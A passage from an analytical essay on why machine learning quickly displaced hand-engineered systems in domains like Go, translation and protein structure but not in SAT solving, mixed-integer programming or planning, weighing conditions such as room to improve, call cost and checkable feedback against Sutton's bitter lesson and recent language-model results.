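- Cheap feedback: a program can reliably judge a new answer within seconds or minutes, without a person or a laboratory.
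- Effort: researchers and companies have put a lot of work and computing power into learning for this task.

In the table, + means the condition holds, ± that it partly holds, and − that it doesn't. The scores are rough judgements, and those for the five engineered domains describe the period before 2025.

| Domain | Rules from data | Room | Affordable calls | No proof | Similar instances | Cheap feedback | Effort | Takeover |
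|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | Quick |
| Translation | + | + | + | + | + | − | + | Quick |
| Go | − | + | + | + | + | + | + | Quick |
| Protein structure | + | + | + | + | ± | − | + | Quick |
| Chess evaluation | − | + | + | + | + | + | ± | Quick |
| SAT | − | ± | − | − | − | + | − | No |
| Mixed-integer programming | − | ± | − | − | ± | + | ± | No |
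| Planning (any valid plan) | − | + | ± | + | + | + | − | No |
| Compilers | ± | ± | + | + | ± | ± | + | Partial |
| Chip placement | ± | ± | + | + | ± | − | + | Disputed |

### Which explanations fit

Fully specifying a task is not enough to keep engineered systems ahead of learned ones. The lack of a full specification could explain why learning succeeded in images, translation and proteins, but learning also succeeded in Go and chess, whose exact rules fit on a page. A program that has the rules must still choose which of millions of possibilities to examine first, and a model can learn to do that from experience.

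The amount of research effort explains even less. Only 21 teams took part in the first three years of the image contest, and a team of three produced the breakthrough. Google put far more effort into chip placement and compilers, with disputed or partial results. Success also attracts effort. In 2013, the year after the breakthrough, 24 teams entered the image contest, so counting researchers after a takeover makes effort look more important than it was.

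Room to improve is the condition that best separates the quick cases from the others. All five quick cases had it, and among the others only planning clearly did, since LAMA left more than a third of the 2023 contest's test tasks unsolved. Planning may be an exception because a planner has to call a learned heuristic for every state it considers, which can take too much computation. Together, room to improve and calls that take little enough computation separate the quick cases from all the others.

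The need for proof and the similarity of instances are weaker explanations. The need for proof rules out replacing the solver with a network, but it doesn't rule out learned branching. Similar instances clearly help, but even a branching network trained and tested on a single family of problems was often only moderately faster than SCIP's default rule.

Before 2025, learning methods progressed slowly in SAT, mixed-integer programming and planning, even though all three had reliable automatic feedback. They progressed quickly in image classification and translation, which lacked such feedback but had millions of examples with answers that people had already supplied. Google's translation experiment shows how weak the automatic feedback was. Further training to raise the BLEU score increased it from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44.

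### Ten cases chosen after the fact

The table supports only tentative conclusions. It has ten cases, and the quick ones were included because they became famous. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, so finding one pair that fits all ten cases is weak evidence, especially since the scores were assigned with the outcomes known. The best pair would no longer fit if planning had a + for affordable calls, which is defensible for a policy that needs only one call per action.

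The conditions can also change. In 2019 most people would probably have given chess a − for whether the search could call a network often enough, because the known networks were far too slow for Stockfish. The fast network changed that score. Room to improve is also hard to judge in advance. In translation and Go, human performance showed how much room was left, but Stockfish was already far stronger than any human. The best evidence that it could still improve was its 2017 match loss to AlphaZero, a learned program from DeepMind.

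Speech recognition is a useful test because it isn't in the table. It would score much like translation: nobody can write down the rules, a model can process a sentence quickly, and nobody expects a proof. Yet *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a change that began with statistical methods in the 1970s and was still going on when deep learning arrived. Favourable conditions therefore don't guarantee a quick takeover. The change may have been slow because the necessary data and computing power didn't exist yet.

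### The bitter lesson

Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Within a single project, researchers have a fixed amount of computation, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. In the long run, this knowledge stops helping and makes the system harder to scale, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

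Engineered solvers seem to contradict this, because experts have been adding knowledge to them for decades and they have kept improving. These domains may be exceptions. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) limits the bitter lesson to stable settings with plenty of data and argues that simple methods with built-in domain knowledge win when conditions shift. Learned branching fits this, since it does better on one family of problems than on a mixed collection. But the argument partly depends on noisy data, where more computation also amplifies the noise, and a SAT formula has none. It also doesn't explain why a general language model did well on newly generated planning tasks, even when all the names were replaced by random strings.

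Some evidence suggests that built-in knowledge can keep its value as systems grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage over networks without them as both became larger. According to the same review, most of the debate about scale and built-in structure rests on assertion and isolated demonstrations, so a few more examples on either side won't settle it.

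The other way to reconcile solvers with the bitter lesson is to say that they are already general methods. Sutton names learning and search as two methods that can make use of unlimited computation. A SAT solver is a search program that handles circuits, timetables and puzzles with the same code. Its developers built in knowledge about clauses and conflicts, not about circuits. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 won mainly through massive search, with little learning, and Sutton counts it as an example of his lesson.

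More computing power often helps solvers only a little, which counts against this explanation for their success. At the 2026 SAT Competition, a machine that could use 32 times as much processor time per formula solved only 9 percent more formulas. On Jeroslow's impossible problems, the smallest possible search tree doubles with every two additional variables, so a thousand times more computing power lets a solver handle only about 20 more variables. In mixed-integer programming, better algorithms contributed more than faster hardware between 2001 and 2020. Solvers are general search methods, but much of their progress has come from human ideas about how to search.

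*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes developers' domain knowledge from a system's specialization. Its example is protein folding, where developers will need to know less and less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The SAT specialists of Green and colleagues partly fit this pattern, since each handles one family of formulas and no human had to write the rook-counting program. But the language model relied on techniques from decades of published research, so its success supports general methods without showing that expert knowledge was unnecessary.

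### Planning and SAT as a test

The results of 2025 and 2026 test the explanations better than the older cases do, because the obstacles remained. Planning and SAT were still fully specified, and the engineered programs were stronger than ever. Language models nevertheless caught up with strong planners on one benchmark, and their SAT programs beat competition winners on many families of formulas, so neither exact rules nor strong engineered programs can be enough to prevent learning methods from catching up.

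The amount of room to improve doesn't predict the planning results very well either, because a new method can make only some kinds of improvement. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, the best engineered planner left far more room to improve in Sokoban than in Spanner, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than that planner in Sokoban and better in Spanner.

For SAT, several conditions changed because the language model wrote the solver instead of working inside it:

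- Call cost no longer mattered during solving.
- The need for proof became a safeguard against errors in untrusted code.
- The variety of formulas became an opportunity, because an agent can write a new program for each family.

Green and colleagues look for tasks that meet similar conditions, with varied workloads, measurable performance and answers that a program can check efficiently. Under these conditions, very little SAT-specific effort was enough. The main experiment used about $25,000 of language-model tokens and produced more than 5,700 solvers. That sum excludes the cost of training the language model, which its developer paid for other reasons. General models can thus bring large amounts of computing power to a field that never attracted such investment itself.

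Easily obtained feedback did not explain the older cases, but it looks much more important here. A network trained on examples needs correct answers in advance, so automatic checking helps it only indirectly. A system that learns or searches by trial and error can use every checked attempt, as AlphaGo Zero did with the results of its games. SAT solving had offered such feedback for decades, but earlier methods could use it only to adjust parameters or individual decisions. Language models can propose whole programs, so the same feedback can now guide much larger changes.

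*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about training. It attributes rapid progress in domains with automatic verification to the high cost of human annotation, and says successes like AlphaGo's require a formal environment, a clear target and a reliable check. This could also explain the planning results, but less directly. The language models could not use the plan checker during the test, so checking can only have helped them in training. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. They don't show which problems those were or how much automatic checking contributed.

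Compilers allow a more controlled comparison. Magellan's inlining rules for LLVM reduced program size, which can be measured exactly, by much more than they improved speed, where measurements are noisy. Better feedback could explain the difference, but the manual rule may also have left less room for improvement in speed than in size.

Timing alone can't show whether checkable feedback is decisive, because language models also improved during these years at many tasks without automatic checks. A better test would be to follow the domains where they haven't yet caught up with hand-engineered systems. If checkable feedback is decisive, agents should progress faster on mixed-integer programming, where a program can quickly check a solution and measure the solving time, than on chip placement, where judging a single layout takes hours of routing. Proofs of optimality are harder to check than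 solutions, so even in mixed-integer programming, progress might come first in finding good solutions.
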